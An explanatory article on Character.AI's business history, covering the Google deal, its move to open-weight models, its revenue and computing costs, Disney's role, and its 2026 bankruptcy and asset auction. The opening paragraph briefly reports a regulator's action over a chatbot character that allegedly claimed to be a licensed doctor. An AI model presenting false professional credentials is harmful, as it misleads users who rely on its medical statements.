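Pennsylvania's May 2026 action concerns a character that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor. An age limit would not solve that problem, because adults can be misled about medical credentials too. Other states had been negotiating with the company over child safety, false professional claims and privacy, but had not reached an agreement when it filed for bankruptcy in October.

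## What business did Anand say he was building, and did it work?

Anand said he was building an entertainment company. Under him, revenue roughly doubled and computing costs fell. But Character.AI was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August 2026, and by October it was bankrupt. Much of his plan followed from a deal the founders had made with Google ten months before he took over.

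### The Google deal

In August 2024 Google agreed to pay about $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to Character.AI's models, and Shazeer and De Freitas returned to Google. About 30 other employees went too, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* called this a "reverse acquihire", a deal in which a large company hires a start-up's founders and researchers and pays for a licence but does not buy the start-up. PYMNTS counted at least six such deals since early 2024 and noted that the companies left behind often struggled to survive.

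Anand saw the deal more favourably. He told Csathy in May 2026 that it was "purely a backward-looking tech licensing deal", meant to help Google improve its Gemini models and unrelated to the app or the newer entertainment plans. He said the deal had given his company "insane clarity".

His description fits the licence, which covered existing technology. It fits the hiring less well, because Google hired the people who would have built the next models. Character.AI stopped developing its own models after they left, so the clarity came partly from having fewer options.

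Very little of the $2.7 billion can have stayed in the business, because at a loss of $8.5 million a month it would have lasted about 26 years. Most of it presumably went to shareholders. The company had reportedly raised nearly $200 million from outside investors, but Csathy noted that it no longer had any, and PYMNTS reported that employees had taken over ownership. Anand therefore had no existing venture capital backer to turn to when money ran short.

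### The switch to open-weight models

By August 2025 Anand had given up the founders' goal of AGI, according to Futurism's account of his WIRED interview. He had also given up building the company's own text models, and Character.AI now relied on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that other companies can run and adapt them. Anand and the press often call these models "open source". The company used models from Meta, which makes Llama, and from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and trained them further. This post-training can teach a general model to stay in character.

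The switch saves most of the cost of training, because another company has already paid for the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Character.AI still has to pay for inference, which means running the finished model to produce replies. Each time a user sends a message, the model has to process the conversation so far and generate a new answer a few letters at a time. TikTok can show one video to a million people at little extra cost, but a million conversations with the same character need a million separate sets of replies. Long sessions therefore help a chatbot service sell advertisements but also raise its costs.

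Sacra, another research firm for investors, described inference as Character.AI's largest cost, at millions of dollars a month, and found that open-weight models had reduced only its research costs. A company can still reduce inference costs by choosing a smaller model or cheaper chips, and Character.AI later moved to cheaper chips.

Futurism objected that the switch undercut what had made the company valuable to its backers. Character.AI and its investors had once promoted the company as a "closed-loop" AI maker, meaning that users' chats provide data to improve the model, which then attracts more users.

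The loop could partly survive the switch, since a company can use its chats to post-train a model that somebody else built. But any rival can start from the same free model, so the company's advantage shrinks to its chats and characters. Even the chats became a doubtful asset. Jones (2026) argued in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company may have had no legal right to collect or use the data behind its models, and that the bankruptcy court should pause the sale until it knew how the company had built them.

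### The entertainment plan

Anand told Csathy, "Think if Roblox, TikTok, and Wattpad had a baby." Roblox hosts games its users build, TikTok shows short videos, and Wattpad publishes amateur fiction, much of it about existing characters. Anand wanted one app to do all three, with entertainment designed around AI from the start.

Several parts of this business already existed when he described it. In August 2025 the company launched a social feed where users shared AI-generated videos and made things together, and it sold ads to brands such as Yelp and the comics platform Webtoon. Users could also play Stories and read Books in the app. A $9.99 monthly subscription included voice calls with characters. In early 2026 the company added in-app purchases.

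This made some economic sense. The company pays to generate a video once and can then show it to many people, so the cost per viewer falls as the audience grows. Advertising also brings in money from people who would never subscribe. A feed with advertising therefore addresses the main weakness of a chat business, though Anand did not spell out this reasoning to Csathy.

Anand's more ambitious goal was for studios to license their characters to Character.AI and earn money from fan activity that usually happens elsewhere. He argued that more people interact with a fandom than with the original film or series, and that studios "don't want to miss out on this generational shift". Csathy compared the idea with Disney's *Frozen*, whose franchise benefited greatly when the studio's lawyers let fans make their own videos with the film's music. But Disney could choose what to tolerate, whereas Character.AI's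 users had been making bots of famous characters for years without asking permission.

Many regular users disliked the app's direction. In May 2026, 404 Media reported that the company had removed several popular chat models and replaced them with a set called Pipsqueak 2. One user called the new model "lobotomized" and generic, and complained that it narrated action but seldom joined in the dialogue. That is a serious fault in an app that sells conversation with characters. Users also faced more advertisements, heavy promotion of a feature that animates characters, age checks and new content filters, although Anand had promised in 2025 to make the filter less intrusive.

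404 Media called this "enshittification", a popular term for online services getting worse as their owners try to make more money from them. We can't tell from the complaints how many users felt this way, because satisfied users seldom contact reporters. Cost may well have influenced the choice of model, but some of the other changes, such as the age checks, were a response to regulators.

### Revenue and costs

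In August 2025 the company hoped to raise "a few hundred million dollars" at a valuation above $1 billion, according to PYMNTS, citing The Information. Its annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $30 million in July, and the company expected that figure to reach $50 million by the end of the year.

The public learned about its costs only after the bankruptcy, from a sworn declaration by Colin Adams, who had replaced Anand as chief executive. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported on the declaration for 404 Media, and Bot Mutiny relayed many of the figures. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, went through the document in detail. Put on one monthly scale, the hopes and the results look like this:

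| Period | Revenue per month | Computing cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.6m in January, from subscriptions alone | $13.8m |
| July 2025 | about $2.5m | $10m (average for 2025) |
| End of 2025, as the company expected | about $4.2m | $10m (average for 2025) |
| August 2026 | $5.3m | $7m (average for January to August) |

The $5.3 million was the company's highest monthly revenue, or about $64 million a year. Revenue therefore passed the 2025 target no later than eight months after the deadline. In mid-2025, the company spent about $4 on computing for each dollar it earned. A year later, it spent about $1.30. By these two measures, Anand's plan was working.

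The business was still far from breaking even. Revenue of $5.3 million and a loss of $8 million to $9 million imply total costs of around $14 million in August 2026. Computing took about $7 million of that, if August was an average month, and salaries and benefits took about $2.5 million. The remaining $4 million to $5 million covered everything else, including lawyers and marketing.

Adams put the number of monthly users at about 12 million, which works out to about 44 cents of revenue and 58 cents of computing costs per user each month. Most users paid nothing directly. The $2.8 million of subscription revenue would correspond to about 280,000 people paying $9.99, or just over 2% of users.

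The growth came mostly from advertising, which rose from about $0.5 million a month in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. Subscriptions supplied the rest. Studio income, which Anand had emphasized in his pitch, was not one of the two main revenue lines Adams described.

### Disney, the bankruptcy and the auction

In 2025, Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop using Disney's copyrighted characters without permission, Koebler reported. On 18 September 2026, Disney announced that it had hired Anand, Character.AI's chief executive, as Disney's chief technology officer.

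Disney and Character.AI also had a transition services agreement with the same date, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so they were doing business more than three weeks before the bankruptcy. Adams, a restructuring specialist at the advisory firm Areté Partners, wrote that Disney had hired the chief executive "up front", before the filing, and described that person as an insider under bankruptcy law. He evidently meant Anand, though he didn't name him. The timing raises a question about conflicting interests, but it is not evidence that Anand's new job affected the terms Disney received.

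Park (2026), in *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits*, relayed a WIRED report that Disney had asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy. Disney reportedly wanted the company's safety technology and other intellectual property without its legal problems. A buyer of a whole company normally takes on its debts and lawsuits, but in a bankruptcy sale the court can transfer individual assets "free and clear" of most such claims, which stay with the old company.

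Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October, with debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company chose a sale from the start, though Chapter 11 would have let it renegotiate its debts and carry on. It warned in *An Update on Character.ai* that it would close the platform if no suitable buyer came forward.

Disney made the opening offer of $20 million, as *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (Knapp, 2026) reported the day after the filing. Lawyers call such a bidder a stalking horse, because its offer sets a minimum for others to beat. But Disney wanted a licence to some of the technology, so the app still needed a buyer.

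A bidder appeared in November, an acquisition company named Smirks and Pangs. It first bid $10 million, a day after its owners registered it in Delaware, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*. Octave Fund I, a venture fund run by a New York investment firm, owns Smirks and Pangs, according to Faisal (2026) in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

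Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The company announced the result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The winner would get the brand, website, apps and AI models and keep the platform running. Disney would pay its original $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the intellectual property and for some of the company's legal claims.

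The company also said that no under-18 users' accounts would go to Smirks and Pangs, a promise that depends on whether it has identified those users correctly. Both sales still needed court approval, and the court moved its hearing from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December. If the Smirks and Pangs deal failed, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, could buy the platform.

The two bids totaled about $52 million, roughly 5% of the $1 billion at which investors had valued the company in 2023. The company had sought about the same valuation from new investors in August 2025.

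### Why did the company fail?

Adams's declaration supports the view that computing costs were the most basic cause. He wrote that the company had always "struggled with profitability" and that its technology was expensive to operate. Rijo puts computing at 45% of total costs. Even in the month with the highest revenue, computing and salaries exceeded income by roughly $4 million before legal fees. Adams had an interest in presenting the business as beyond rescue, since he was asking the court for a quick sale, but he gave these figures under oath.

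One company's accounts are not enough to support Koebler's conclusion that the economics of AI do not work. AI companion apps earned $150 million in mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Those apps may be losing money too, but demand was clearly growing. Character.AI's costs were falling while its income rose, and the declaration does not show whether its income would eventually have covered its costs.

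The loss of teenage users is the weakest of the explanations. Revenue peaked nine months after the under-18 ban took full effect, so the ban did not stop the business from growing, although it may have slowed its growth. Removing teenagers who used the free service would also have lowered the computing bill.

The fall from 20 million monthly users in 2025 to Adams's 12 million looks more serious, though Adams did not say when the company counted the 12 million, and the two figures may rest on different methods. If the fall is real, it is about four times the 2 million users that the press expected the ban to remove. Undeclared minors could account for some of the difference, and so could adults who disliked the new models, the advertisements or the age checks.

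The lawsuits probably did more damage by scaring off investors than through legal fees. The company told the court that legal costs had contributed to its failure. But even if legal fees made up all of the $4 million to $5 million in expenses other than computing and salaries, eliminating them would have only roughly halved the loss. Adams wrote that the lawsuits and regulators had deterred investors, and that many employees had left because they doubted the company would last.

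New funding might have made the difference. At its August 2026 rate of losses, the company could have run for almost two years on $200 million, the low end of what it had hoped to raise a year earlier.
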